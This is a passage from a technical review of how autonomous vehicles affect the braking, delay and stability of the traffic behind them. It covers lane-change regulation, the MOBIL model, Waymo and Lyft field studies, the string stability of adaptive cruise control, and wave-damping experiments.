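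When the system detects no vehicle behind it in the target lane, it must still assume that one is at the edge of its rear sensors' range, approaching at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. For a car changing lanes at 100 km/h on a road with a 130 km/h limit, the sensors must therefore reach at least 43 m behind. After moving in with too little headway for the driver behind, the system must wait at least 2 s before braking any harder, unless the situation requires it.

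The 3 m/s² limit covers how hard the other driver has to brake but not how long. A lane change that makes someone slow from 130 to 60 km/h at just under 3 m/s², which takes about 6.5 s, still complies. The regulation is less strict about milder braking. When the system proposes a lane change for the driver to confirm, it must "aim not to" make an approaching vehicle brake unless the traffic situation makes that necessary.

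An amended version of UN Regulation No. 171 came into force on 26 September 2025, according to UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises the proposal behind it, which extends the rules to manoeuvres that the system starts by itself and adds provisions on how braking increases from one vehicle to the next in a line.

### MOBIL and the politeness factor

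A driving policy can weigh other people's braking even when a lane change is legal. MOBIL, a lane-changing rule whose name stands for minimising the overall braking that lane changes induce, does this with two conditions. Let $a$ be an acceleration if the vehicle stays in its lane and $\tilde a$ the acceleration if it moves. The subscript $c$ marks the vehicle that may change lanes, $n$ the follower it would have in the new lane and $o$ its present follower. The conditions are

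$$\tilde a_n > -b_{\text{safe}}$$

$$\tilde a_c - a_c > p\,\bigl[(a_n - \tilde a_n) + (a_o - \tilde a_o)\bigr] + \Delta a$$

The safety condition rejects any lane change that would make the new follower brake harder than $b_{\text{safe}}$, typically 4 m/s². The other condition requires the vehicle's own gain in acceleration to exceed the followers' combined loss, weighted by a *politeness factor* $p$, by more than a threshold $\Delta a$ of about 0.2 m/s². This threshold prevents pointless lane changes. Typical values of $p$ range from 0, for purely selfish behavior, to 0.5.

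Suppose an autonomous vehicle stuck behind a lorry could accelerate 0.8 m/s² harder in the next lane, but a driver there would have to brake at 1.25 m/s² instead of holding speed. With $p=0$, the vehicle changes lanes because its gain of 0.8 m/s² exceeds the required 0.2 m/s². With $p=0.5$, it stays because it would need a gain of more than 0.83 m/s². If leaving its lane also let the driver now behind it accelerate 0.5 m/s² harder, the required gain at the same $p$ would fall to 0.58 m/s² and the vehicle would change lanes.

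When only the safety condition protects followers ($p=0$), a vehicle could make one brake at 3.9 m/s² to gain 0.3 m/s² of acceleration. This would count as a hard braking event and break the UN limit. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* presents the politeness factor $p$ as a way to prevent lane changes that obstruct other drivers for a marginal advantage.

MOBIL gets its accelerations from a car-following model, so it inherits that model's errors. With the Intelligent Driver Model settings used above, it would reject even the cut-in at 20 m. Other simulators have similar rules. In Vissim, users can set the largest deceleration that a vehicle making a necessary lane change may impose on the vehicle behind (PTV Group, *Applications and driving behavior parameters of lane changing*). How hard followers brake behind such lane changes in a simulation therefore depends partly on the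 user's setting.

### Braking behind real lane changes

In autumn 2024, researchers tested cars with lane-changing assistance in ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Mattas, Vass and colleagues (*Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, 2025) identified 692 lane changes by six instrumented cars. In 161 of them, another of the instrumented cars was within 100 m in the target lane, so they could record exactly how its driver reacted. These 161 include both manual and assisted lane changes, and only three of the assisted systems, labelled A, B and C, had enough data to compare.

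The researchers judged each lane change by comparing the starting distance with the minimum in UN Regulation 171, simulating how hard an attentive driver would have to brake, and measuring how hard the real driver did brake. All three systems sometimes moved in closer than the regulation allows, as did human drivers. The American cars did not have to comply with the regulation. The researchers also applied only the 1.4 s reaction time, so some of these lane changes might have passed with the shorter reaction time.

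The real drivers braked less than the distances or the simulation implied, because people temporarily accept a short gap after a lane change instead of braking to restore it. Still, all three systems often caused decelerations of 0.5 to 3 m/s². Car A once moved in so close that the driver behind had to brake at more than 3 m/s². The people in the cars considered this lane change unsafe, and the team chose not to try to reproduce it.

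One such event is too few to estimate how often car A does this, but it is a serious finding because the systems repeated their manoeuvres very consistently. The milder braking is harder to interpret. A human driver requested each of these lane changes, so the system did not fully control its timing. The following drivers were also members of the research team, in contact with the other cars, and may have reacted more calmly than unsuspecting drivers would.

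Recordings from Waymo's vehicles include followers who were not part of an experiment. In *Exploring Discretionary Lane-changing Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles Using the Waymo Open Dataset*, Wen, Huang and colleagues searched about 157 hours of driving for optional lane changes, such as moving to a faster lane. They found 180 by Waymo vehicles and 178 by human drivers, all on city streets. According to the expanded version, *Analysis of discretionary lane-changing behaviors of autonomous vehicles based on real-world data*, they included only cases with a moving follower less than 75 m behind.

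| Follower's behaviour during the lane change | Behind a Waymo | Behind a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Mean standard deviation of speed | 0.85 m/s | 1.05 m/s |
| Mean standard deviation of acceleration | 0.38 m/s² | 0.39 m/s² |
| Share whose speed changed by more than 20% | 43% | 50% |

Followers' speeds varied about 19% less behind the Waymos, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Their acceleration, which is closer to what a following driver feels, did not differ significantly. The third comparison is also weak evidence, because with samples of this size the true gap could be anywhere from about 18 points in the Waymos' favour to 3 points against them, and because the count includes followers that sped up. Wen and colleagues conclude that Waymo's lane changes are more comfortable for the driver behind, but their acceleration data do not establish this.

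They also estimate that a crash follows 1% of Waymo lane changes and 2% of human ones. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the rates are implausibly high. At 2%, someone who changed lanes ten times a day would crash about every five days.

Other research on Waymo recordings suggests the opposite. Ali, Sharma and Chen (2024), in *Investigating autonomous vehicle discretionary lane-changing execution behaviour*, studied how the vehicles make optional lane changes, and a follow-up examined the human drivers behind them. *Introducing the Transitional Autonomous Vehicle Lane-Changing Dataset* (Sharma, He and Chen, 2026) reports that the Waymos took longer to change lanes and left larger gaps than human drivers, but that the follow-up, which used DRAC, found a higher risk of rear-end collision behind the Waymos.

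These results are compatible, because DRAC depends on the square of the closing speed but only on the first power of the gap. Suppose a human driver moves in 10 m ahead of a follower and is 2 m/s slower, while a Waymo moves in 30 m ahead but is 5 m/s slower. DRAC is 0.2 m/s² behind the human and 0.42 m/s² behind the Waymo, even though the Waymo left three times the gap. With that much room, the Waymo's follower may well slow down gradually, which would keep the variation in speed low. The same lane changes can therefore score well on speed variation and badly on DRAC, though it is unclear whether this explains the Waymo findings.

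Wen and colleagues used only data from the lane change itself, which took about 6.5 s on average, so they would miss any braking by followers afterwards.

All of these studies also measure braking per lane change. A policy that waits until nobody is behind it may hardly appear in the data, because the researchers select cases with a follower nearby. If a cautious policy changes lanes half as often as a human driver and causes the same braking each time, it causes half as much braking per kilometre. But a policy that waits may hold up its own lane for longer.

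Sharma and colleagues ran 152 trials on a public road in North Carolina, in which a car under supervised self-driving had to leave a lane reserved for right turns. They varied its speed and position relative to the cars in the next lane, so researchers can examine the effect of each. The following cars used adaptive cruise control in 72 trials and also drove themselves in the other 80. The data can therefore show how automated followers brake for a cut-in, but not how human drivers do.

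### Braking with other causes

Road recordings don't show how the driver behind would have braked without the autonomous vehicle. If a Waymo changes lanes 50 m before a red light, the driver behind would have braked for the light anyway, so an evaluator should at least exclude cases near signals and queues or analyze them separately.

A car can decelerate uphill without braking. Coasting up a 5% slope, it decelerates at about 0.5 m/s² from gravity alone, which is enough to reach the lower threshold that Mattas and colleagues use. Brake-light data or a correction for the slope would help distinguish this from braking, but many recordings include neither.

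The follower's own behaviour is harder to separate from the autonomous vehicle's effect. In the sharp-braking example, a driver with the normal 26 m gap brakes at 4 m/s². A tailgater 10 m behind, reacting after the same 1.6 s, would need to brake at almost 8 m/s² to avoid a collision. The autonomous vehicle did the same thing in both cases, and most people would blame the tailgater for the difference. But this doesn't completely excuse the policy, because a vehicle that can detect a tailgater can start braking earlier. UN Regulation 171 avoids the problem by basing its limit on a standard reaction time and gap rather than on the actual driver's behaviour.

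### Noise in acceleration data

Most recordings contain positions, from which researchers have to calculate speed and then acceleration, and each step magnifies errors. If positions recorded ten times a second have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the calculated acceleration has an error of about 2.4 m/s². Without smoothing, a car at a steady speed would repeatedly appear to brake hard.

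Rahmani, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, found sudden jumps in speed in recordings from both Waymo and Lyft vehicles. They replaced any point that implied an acceleration or deceleration above 10 m/s² with an average of its neighbours, then filtered out fluctuations faster than about one every 2 s. Sharma and colleagues average their position data over one second, even though it is accurate to about a centimetre.

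Smoothing distorts the braking metrics. The shortest event that Dong and colleagues would count is 0.3 s of braking at 3 m/s². Averaging over one second lowers its peak to 0.9 m/s², so it is no longer counted. Sharp braking keeps its peak of 4 m/s², but its time above 3 m/s² falls from 2.5 to 2 s and its time above 0.5 m/s² rises to about 3.3 s. Hard braking rates from two datasets are therefore comparable only if both were smoothed in the same way.

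Setting a minimum event time keeps isolated errors from being counted as events. In the expressway data that Laughter checked, accelerations beyond 8 m/s² in either direction made up only 0.046% of frames, but at 24 frames a second that is still about one such frame for every 90 s of driving. An event lasting 0.3 s needs at least seven consecutive frames, so a single bad frame cannot create one.

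### Delay without braking

Even perfect acceleration data would miss most of the delay caused by the slow cruiser. Each follower loses 15 s but brakes for only 3 s, and a recording that starts at the street entrance misses that braking too. A vehicle that is slow to move off at a green light delays the drivers behind it without making them brake, since they are already stationary.

Braking time excludes the time a driver spends waiting behind a stalled vehicle. A driver who stops from 15 m/s at a comfortable rate brakes for 9 s, whether they then wait ten seconds or fifty minutes.

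Some drivers avoid braking by accelerating or changing lanes. Chung and colleagues note that models of lane changing often let the driver behind do either instead of yielding. A driver who swerves into the next lane to avoid a cut-in may record no forced deceleration, and the driver who then has to brake may not be among those measured.

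## How far a disturbance spreads behind the vehicle

Sometimes a driver further back has to brake harder than the one directly behind the autonomous vehicle. Suppose the vehicle slows from 15 to 5 m/s and each driver loses 10% more speed than the driver ahead, perhaps from reacting late and then overcorrecting. The first follower loses 11 m/s instead of 10, a difference that driver would hardly notice. The fifth would have to lose 16.1 m/s but is travelling at only 15, so that driver stops.

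| Vehicle | Speed lost if each driver loses 10% more | Speed lost if each driver loses 10% less |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicle | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| First follower | 11 m/s | 9 m/s |
| Second follower | 12.1 m/s | 8.1 m/s |
| Third follower | 13.3 m/s | 7.3 m/s |
| Fourth follower | 14.6 m/s | 6.6 m/s |
| Fifth follower | 15 m/s (stops) | 5.9 m/s |

A study that measured only first followers would find a speed difference of 2 m/s between these two lines of traffic. By the fifth follower, the difference is 9 m/s, and one line has stopped.

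### String stability and the peak speed-loss ratio

Engineers call a line of vehicles *string stable* if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes from vehicle to vehicle. The right-hand column of the table describes a stable line, and the left-hand column describes an unstable one. The closely spaced Newell followers in the three example policies are on the boundary between the two because they repeat every slowdown unchanged.

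String stability depends on the vehicles that respond to a disturbance, not on the one that starts it. An autonomous vehicle therefore affects it mainly as a follower, by softening or worsening the slowdowns that reach it from ahead. In the disturbance test that Dong and colleagues designed, a separately controlled leader brakes sharply in front of a fixed set of followers. The policy under test drives either all the other vehicles or about 30% of them. The result is the *peak speed-loss ratio*, the largest drop in speed among the followers divided by the leader's drop:

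$$A_i = \bigl[\bar v_i - \min_t v_i(t)\bigr]_+ \qquad G = \frac{\max_i A_i}{A_0}$$

Here $\bar v_i$ is the average speed of vehicle $i$ before the event, the minimum is taken over a set period afterwards, and $A_0$ is the leader's drop in speed. For the unstable line in the table, the ratio is 1.46 with four followers and 1.5 with five. It would still be 1.5 with fifty, because no vehicle can lose more than 15 m/s. For the stable line, the ratio is 0.9 for any number of followers. It would also be 0.9 if the second follower did not slow at all, so the ratio shows whether a slowdown grew but not how far back it reached.

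The ratio divides by the leader's drop in speed, $A_0$, so a leader that slows unnecessarily does not get a worse score. Gentle and sharp braking both score 1. Slow cruising has no score, because the vehicle never slows down on the street and $A_0$ is zero.

Dong and colleagues warn that the ratio also includes speed changes the followers were already making. If a follower's speed varies between 13 and 17 m/s both before and after the event, the formula gives it a loss of 2 m/s. If the leader slows by only 1 m/s, the ratio would then be at least 2 even if no follower responded. Repeating the run without the leader's braking would show how much of the loss would have occurred anyway.

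### Measuring the reach of one lane change

Real traffic cannot be repeated this way, and speeds on a busy road vary all the time. Hou and colleagues developed a way to separate the effect of one lane change from this background variation, using recordings that track every vehicle on a long stretch of road.

They first estimate when the disturbance reaches each follower. In Newell's model, a slowdown takes one time lag to pass from a vehicle to the next. Hou and colleagues fit that lag, $\tau_j$, to each driver's recorded path and add up the lags:

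$$T_i = T_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i}\tau_j$$

where $T_0$ is the moment the lane change begins and $T_i$ the earliest moment at which follower $i$ should feel it. With lags of 1.6 s, the fifth follower's moment comes 8 s after the start. Everything that driver did before then serves as a sample of normal driving. Using $T_0$ for everyone would throw away much of this sample for the drivers furthest back.

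The next step compares each follower's speed with that of the vehicle just ahead of the newcomer, which the lane change does not affect. Over half-second intervals, the *travel distance bias* is

$$B_i(k) = \int_{T_i+(k-1)\Delta t}^{T_i+k\Delta t}\bigl(v_i(t)-v_{\text{ahead}}(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

A follower at 13 m/s behind a vehicle at 15 m/s falls one metre further behind in half a second, which gives a bias of −1 m. If the vehicle ahead also slows to 13 m/s, the bias is zero, but a delay measured against free flow would not be.

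The bias is rarely zero, even in undisturbed traffic. Hou and colleagues therefore calculate each driver's normal range, one standard deviation either side of the mean, separately for gains and losses. A follower counts as affected only if its bias stays outside that range for longer than it ever did before $T_i$. They then subtract the edge of the range from the bias, so if a driver's normal losses run from 0.2 to 0.6 m per interval, a loss of 1 m counts as 0.4 m. They search back along the lane until they find two successive unaffected drivers, then add up the corrected values for every follower ahead of them.

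If the same driver loses only 0.1 m in an interval, that is also outside the normal range, so the formula records a gain of 0.1 m. The correction can therefore make a lane change appear to benefit a driver who follows unusually steadily afterwards.

Hou and colleagues applied the method to 228 lane changes by human drivers on Japanese expressways. They left out merges, exits and cases where another vehicle further back later moved into either lane.

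| Average per lane change | Lane entered | Lane left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of the effect | 23.8 s | 25 s |
| Vehicles affected | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Corrected distance, all followers | −10.8 m | +4.7 m |
| Corrected distance, first follower only | −2.1 m | +3.5 m |

The first follower in the lane that the vehicle entered accounts for only a fifth of the distance lost there, while the first follower in the lane it left accounts for three-quarters of the distance gained. Measuring only these two followers would show a net gain of 1.4 m from the manoeuvre, although traffic lost 6.1 m overall.

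These distances are small. At 15 m/s, 10.8 m equals a delay of 0.7 vehicle-seconds, compared with 26.7 for gentle braking in front of four closely spaced drivers. The distances probably understate the full delay in dense traffic. In Newell's model, a car that enters a dense lane at 15 m/s takes up 31 m, and everyone behind eventually has to drop back by that much. Real drivers often have room to spare or accept a shorter gap for a while, and the corrected distance excludes any slow adjustment within a driver's normal range. It is therefore more useful for comparing lane changes than for calculating total delay.

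Earlier methods fixed the measurement area and period in advance. In a 2006 pilot study, Coifman and colleagues estimated the delay from lane changes between two roadside detectors, so they measured the effect only within that stretch. This needs far less data than tracking every car. But the estimate leaves out drivers upstream of the first detector if the disturbance reaches them, and it may include slowdowns with other causes if the detectors are far apart. Hou and colleagues describe other studies that looked only at the driver immediately behind, and only until the lane change was complete, by which time the fifth follower may not have reacted.

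This study gives no equivalent figures for autonomous vehicles. The method would work on them, but it needs long stretches of road. Recordings from the autonomous vehicle's own sensors would miss most of the vehicles following it.

### Cruise control that amplified slowdowns

Most field evidence on automated followers comes from *adaptive cruise control*, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead while a person steers. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. They described each car by a formula in which its acceleration depends on the gap and on the difference in speed:

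$$\dot v = k_1\,(s-\eta-t_h v) + k_2\,(v_{\text{lead}}-v)$$

The gap is $s$, the standstill gap is $\eta$, and $t_h$ is the time gap the system tries to keep. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how strongly the car reacts to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed. The full version adds a sensor delay. Without the delay, one can work out how such a car responds to a leader whose speed rises and falls regularly. The car never exaggerates the leader's swings, at any frequency, if

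$$k_1 t_h^2 + 2k_2 t_h \ge 2$$

A long time gap and a strong reaction to differences in speed both make the condition easier to meet. For the seven cars, the left-hand side is between 0.3 and 0.9 at both their shortest and longest gap settings. None is close to stable, and the sensor delay makes the condition harder to meet. A car with a 1.5 s time gap and a $k_1$ of 0.05 would need a $k_2$ of about 0.63 per second, nearly twice the highest value in the tests.

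Gunter and colleagues then put seven cars of the same model in a line behind a leader travelling at 50 mph, with cruise control set to its shortest gap. When the leader slowed by 6 mph, each car behind it braked more than the one ahead. The last car had slowed by 25 mph when its cruise control switched off and the driver took over. The peak speed-loss ratio was about 4. If the growth was even along the line, each car lost about 23% more speed than the one in front. The first follower would then have slowed by 7.4 mph, compared with the leader's 6 mph, which would look harmless on its own.

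The same cars may damp other disturbances. If the sensor delay is again left out, the formula implies that the model in the platoon test would amplify swings longer than about 23 s and damp shorter ones. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) tested a 2015 electric car in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*. They also found that its system, though unstable, could still reduce some disturbances in lines of moderate length. In *Car-following behavior characteristics of adaptive cruise control vehicles based on empirical experiments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) had two identical electric cars follow a human driver through 96 planned slowdowns. A single car amplified some and damped others, depending on the gap setting, the speed and how the leader braked. The slowdowns grew more from the first automated car to the second than from the leader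 to the first, so a test with one automated car may underestimate how much a long line of them would amplify a disturbance.

Gunter and colleagues did not test whether this is worse than human driving. In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that 25 people driving in a line near Hefei in China absorbed small disturbances, while a simulated line with cruise control turned them into stop-and-go waves. The comparison is uneven because the human drivers were real, while the cars with cruise control were simulated and identical. However, the cruise control model came from the American tests, and it had predicted less amplification than occurred in the seven-car experiment.

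Mixed traffic should fall between all-human traffic and traffic entirely on cruise control. Suppose each human driver loses 5% less speed than the vehicle ahead, and each car on cruise control loses 23% more. A long line would begin to amplify disturbances once about one vehicle in five used cruise control. The 5% is an assumption, but the calculation shows how a system that caused no trouble in early trials could cause a great deal once it became common.

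In *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to 196 recordings of a Waymo following a human driver and 1,032 of one human following another. String instability, in which a disturbance grows as it passes from car to car, was less common among the Waymos. The recordings last only about 20 s each, mostly on city streets, and none shows one Waymo following another, so this result is a prediction from fitted parameters rather than an observation of a disturbance dying out.

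### One car that damped the waves

Stop-and-go waves can form without an accident or lane change. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) put 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 m around and asked the drivers to follow as if in rush-hour traffic, closing any gap that opened. In each run, a wave formed within three minutes, with cars repeatedly braking and speeding up. The researchers then changed how one car was driven.

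In their most successful run, that car held a steady target speed unless the gap ahead became too short. A car driving at the average speed of the traffic covers the same distance in the same time without copying every stop and start, so the cars behind it have a smoother leader to follow. In a second run, a trained person drove this way without automation, and in a third, the car calculated its target speed from its own recent speeds.

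| Change from the wave period to the best controlled period | Automated, target set from outside | Trained human driver | Automated, own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in speed | −81% | −50% | −55% |
| Fuel per kilometre | −43% | −22% | −28% |
| Braking events per vehicle-kilometre | 8.58 to 0.12 | 9.50 to 2.27 | 9.66 to 2.47 |
| Vehicles per hour | +14% | +10% | −2.5% |

In the first two runs, the waves returned when the special driving stopped, which is good evidence that this driving had suppressed them. The size of the benefit is less certain because the table uses the best controlled period from each run. Stern and colleagues based their braking threshold on the braking they observed during the waves, so their braking events are not comparable with the hard braking rates in other studies.

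A ring is a demanding but artificial setting. Each car had only about 12 m of road, including its own length, and nobody could change lanes. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, put the density of waves in such experiments at roughly ten times that of real motorways. Drivers were also told to close gaps, which removed space that might have absorbed a disturbance. This may partly explain why people created waves on the ring but damped them in Hefei.

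In November 2022, researchers tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville with 100 specially controlled cars. The team reports on the project's Vanderbilt University website, *CIRCLES*, that automated vehicles can smooth stop-and-go waves when they make up about 5% of traffic. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) gives detailed results for one of those cars, which used its own control method in one of the four lanes during a morning rush hour. Speed variance was 50% lower over the 1.4 km behind the car than in front of it. The effect was strongest between 200 and 400 m behind the car, and oscillations reappeared at about 600 m.

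If cars in slow traffic are about 25 m apart, a 600 m stretch holds 24. One controlled car for every 24 others in the lane is 4% of traffic, close to the project's 5%. But the comparison between cars ahead and cars behind comes from a single drive, and a wave can change by itself as it moves. The other lanes looked rougher, which makes chance less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Ji and colleagues list a fuel saving of 12 to 16% from a field test by Jang and colleagues, in which several cars used controllers trained by trial and error. That is about a third of the best result on the ring. Ji and colleagues also estimated how much anyone could save on the same motorway. Using nine weeks of rush-hour data, they calculated the smoothest speed profile that would get each car to its destination at the same time as before without falling more than 0.1 miles behind its original path. With these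 profiles, passenger cars would emit 10 to 14% less carbon dioxide, depending on the lane.

The limit on the gap matters because a car can pass through a wave without stopping only if it hangs back beforehand, sometimes by as much as 0.2 miles. Ji and colleagues report that in earlier field tests, other drivers cut into such gaps and impatient drivers behind began to tailgate. A wave-damping policy can therefore cause some of the lane changes and short headways that count against it in other metrics.

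### The queue behind a slow vehicle

A driver cannot tell whether the car ahead is hanging back to absorb a traffic wave or just driving too slowly. Traffic theorists call a slow vehicle that others cannot easily pass a *moving bottleneck*. The central planning software in the Nashville trial treated its controlled cars as moving bottlenecks, choosing their speeds to spread congested traffic more evenly along the road.

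The size of the queue depends on how fast others catch up. Suppose the slow cruiser leaves the example street for a long two-lane road, still at 12 m/s, where 600 cars an hour approach from behind at 15 m/s. They are 90 m apart. In Newell's model, a car following at 12 m/s needs 26 m, so each new arrival has to close another 64 m at 3 m/s. The queue therefore gains a car every 21 s. The back of the queue moves at

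$$w = \frac{q_2-q_1}{k_2-k_1}$$

where $q$ is the flow in vehicles per second, $k$ is the number of vehicles per metre, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for traffic before and after it joins the queue. Here $w$ is 10.8 m/s, so the whole queue travels forward while growing longer. If more than about 1,650 cars an hour arrived, $w$ would be negative and the back of the queue would move backwards along the road, reaching drivers who are nowhere near the slow vehicle.

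Overtaking limits how long the queue grows. Without a queue, a car would catch up with the slow cruiser every 30 s, so the queue stays short if at least one driver can overtake in that time. Where drivers can use another lane, a lasting queue forms only if there is more traffic than the remaining lanes can carry.

Road engineers have measured this kind of hold-up for decades. The *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference on how much traffic roads can carry, long used *percent time-spent-following*, the average share of a trip that drivers spend stuck behind slower vehicles because they cannot pass. Nobody can observe that directly from the roadside, so engineers counted vehicles less than 3 s behind the one ahead. The seventh edition (2022) uses *follower density* instead, with a limit of 2.5 s:

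$$\text{follower density} = \frac{\text{share of vehicles following} \times \text{flow}}{\text{average speed}}$$

If half the vehicles on a road carrying 600 an hour are following, and the average speed is 50 km/h, there are 6 followers per kilometre. This measure suits the long two-lane road well. It is useless on the crowded example street, where the four drivers are about 2.1 s apart at 15 m/s and count as followers even when nobody is slowing them down. It also doesn't count an autonomous vehicle that stays 3 s behind a slow lorry as a follower, so replacing human drivers with such vehicles would improve the figure without shortening anyone's journey time.

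Some laws require slow drivers to pull over when the queue behind them reaches a set length. Under California's Vehicle Code, a driver going slower than normal traffic on a two-lane highway where passing is unsafe must turn off once five or more vehicles have formed a line behind. The driver must do so at the next marked turnout or wherever there is enough room to turn off safely. Washington State has a similar rule with the same threshold.

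In the example, the fifth car joins the queue after 106 s, when the slow cruiser has driven about 1.3 km. By then the followers have lost a total of 43 vehicle-seconds. If the vehicle never pulls over, the total reaches about 1,630 vehicle-seconds after ten minutes. If it lets everyone past each time the queue reaches five, the total for ten minutes of driving is about 230. The vehicle has no duty under the rule when only four cars are behind it, however long they have been there. The count is therefore easy for a driver or a computer to apply, but it is only a rough guide to the delay.

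### Smooth traffic can still be slow

The slow cruiser causes no wave on the example street, so it would score very well on most measures of how disturbances spread, even though it delays its followers more than either braking policy does.

When Stern and colleagues first switched on the automated controller in the ring-road test, they set its target to 6.5 m/s. Variation in speed fell by almost half and braking events by 60%, but throughput also fell, from 1,827 to 1,780 vehicles per hour, and a lap took about a second longer than it had with the wave. At 7.5 m/s, a lap was five seconds shorter than with the wave, and traffic was smoother still. At 8 m/s, the target was higher than the speed the traffic could reach, and the wave came back. A policy tuned only to reduce speed variation could easily settle on a target that is too low, particularly if it has no information about traffic further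 ahead.

The driving of Waymo's vehicles may reflect a similar trade-off. In the recordings that Hu and colleagues analysed, curves fitted to the data give a median headway of about 3.5 s for the Waymos and 2.7 s for human drivers. The Waymos also took longer to respond to the vehicle ahead. Long gaps make it easier to absorb a slowdown, but Hu and colleagues conclude that the vehicles increased safety while reducing traffic efficiency.

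## Whether people follow an autonomous vehicle as they follow a person

The four followers in the worked examples behave the same way behind any vehicle, but real drivers may not. Researchers usually fit car-following models to recordings of people driving behind other human drivers. If people keep a different distance or brake differently behind an autonomous vehicle, a simulator based on these models will miscalculate the delay and braking that the vehicle causes.

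Drivers behind an autonomous vehicle could be responding to how it moves or to their belief that it is autonomous. Car-following models already take the leader's speed as an input, so a smoother leader produces a smoother simulated follower. Only a response to the vehicle's identity, such as trusting it and following more closely, would require different parameter values. Few studies separate the two responses.

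### Recordings from public roads

*Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behaviour of Human Drivers*, by Zhang, Masoud and Masoud, reports the largest difference in headway. It combines recordings from 23 autonomous cars, which Lyft ran on a fixed route in Palo Alto, California, from October 2019 to March 2020, with recordings from NGSIM. NGSIM is a US government collection from 2005 and 2006, from which the paper uses two Californian freeways and a Los Angeles boulevard. The median headway was 1.38 s behind an autonomous car and 2.48 s behind a human driver, and headways varied less behind the autonomous cars.

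Balancing the groups reduced the sample from 537,060 headways to 325, and the number behind autonomous cars from 5,774 to about 50. The researchers also report mean headways of 0.41 and 0.85 s, which cannot describe the same data as the medians. If half the headways are at least 1.38 s, the mean must be at least 0.69 s.

All the drivers behind autonomous cars were in the right-hand lane of one city route, while the comparison group included drivers recorded on freeways about 14 years earlier with different sensors. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between human-led pairs in the two datasets, so the year and the sensors probably don't explain the whole gap. Speed might explain it, because their statistical model does not include speed. In Newell's car-following model, a driver with fixed parameters has a headway of 3 s at 5 m/s and 2.1 s at 15 m/s, a difference nearly as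 large as the one they found.

The researchers' data selection may also have shortened the measured headways behind autonomous cars. When a follower's headway changed for no apparent reason, they assumed that the driver had just recognised the autonomous car, and kept only the data from after the change. But a driver who is simply catching up also goes from a long headway to a short one, and this filter would keep only the short one. They did not apply the filter to drivers following human-driven cars.

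Huang, Wen and colleagues, in *Sharing the Road*, avoided several of these problems by taking both groups from the same Waymo recordings and letting the difference vary with speed. They compared 229 cases of a human driver following a Waymo on a highway with 1,246 of one human following another. They measured the time gap from bumper to bumper, which excludes the length of the car. At 30 km/h, their fitted lines give about 1.6 s behind a Waymo and 1.8 s behind a person. At 100 km/h, they give 2.0 s behind a Waymo and 1.8 s behind a person. There was no significant difference between 45 and 85 km/h. At 54 km/h, the speed of the example street, the lines are 0.05 s apart.

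This is better evidence than the comparison of Lyft and NGSIM, although it comes from highways rather than city streets. It is less useful on smoothness because, at high speed, followers' speeds varied more behind Waymos according to the abstract but less according to the results section.

### Drivers who did not know what they were following

In a test-track experiment at Texas A&M University, nine people followed a car that reproduced either human speed profiles or smoother ones calculated with a formula for automated driving. Nobody told them which was which, so any difference in their driving was a response to the car's movement. Zhang and Talebpour (2023), in *Characterizing Human–Automated Vehicle Interactions*, used the data to check whether the Intelligent Driver Model could represent the difference. The model sets a follower's acceleration to

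$$a_{\text{IDM}} = a_{\max}\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}\,b}}$$

where $v$ is the follower's speed, $v_0$ its desired speed, $s$ the gap ahead and $\Delta v$ the closing speed. The desired gap $s^*$ depends on the standstill gap $s_0$, the desired headway $T$, the maximum acceleration $a_{\max}$ and the comfortable deceleration $b$.

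None of the fitted settings differed significantly between the two kinds of leader. The desired headway was 1.52 s behind the human profiles and 1.53 s behind the automated ones. The researchers then used an extended model in which the acceleration varies at random around the predicted value:

$$a \sim N\!\left(a_{\text{IDM}},\, \sigma^2\right)$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ was 0.38 m/s² behind the human profiles and 0.11 m/s² behind the automated ones, a highly significant difference. Zhang and Talebpour interpret this as less uncertainty in how people drive behind an automated vehicle. However, $\sigma$ covers everything the formula fails to predict, so it may be lower partly because a follower is easier to model when the leader drives smoothly. The significance test also treats the 85 drives as independent, although they came from only nine people.

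Rahmati and colleagues, who ran the experiment, reported shorter headways behind the automated profiles, while Mahdinia and colleagues analyzed the same experiment and found no significant difference in average spacing.

*Preventing Crashes in Mixed Traffic with Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Sharma, Talebpour and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar test in a driving simulator with 48 people aged 18 to 30. Each participant followed one car through eight stop signs on a road with a 30 mph speed limit. For half the participants, the lead car was scripted to represent an autonomous vehicle. It accelerated at 0.5 m/s² and braked at a constant 1, 2.25, 2.75 or 3.25 m/s². For the other half, the lead car replayed the speeds of four experienced drivers.

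In the main result, participants' deceleration differed from that of the scripted car (p = 0.04) but not from that of the human-modelled one (p = 0.85). This is weak evidence, because the researchers found no difference for any of the four scripted braking rates when they tested them separately. They also compared followers with leaders, when they should have compared the two groups of followers.

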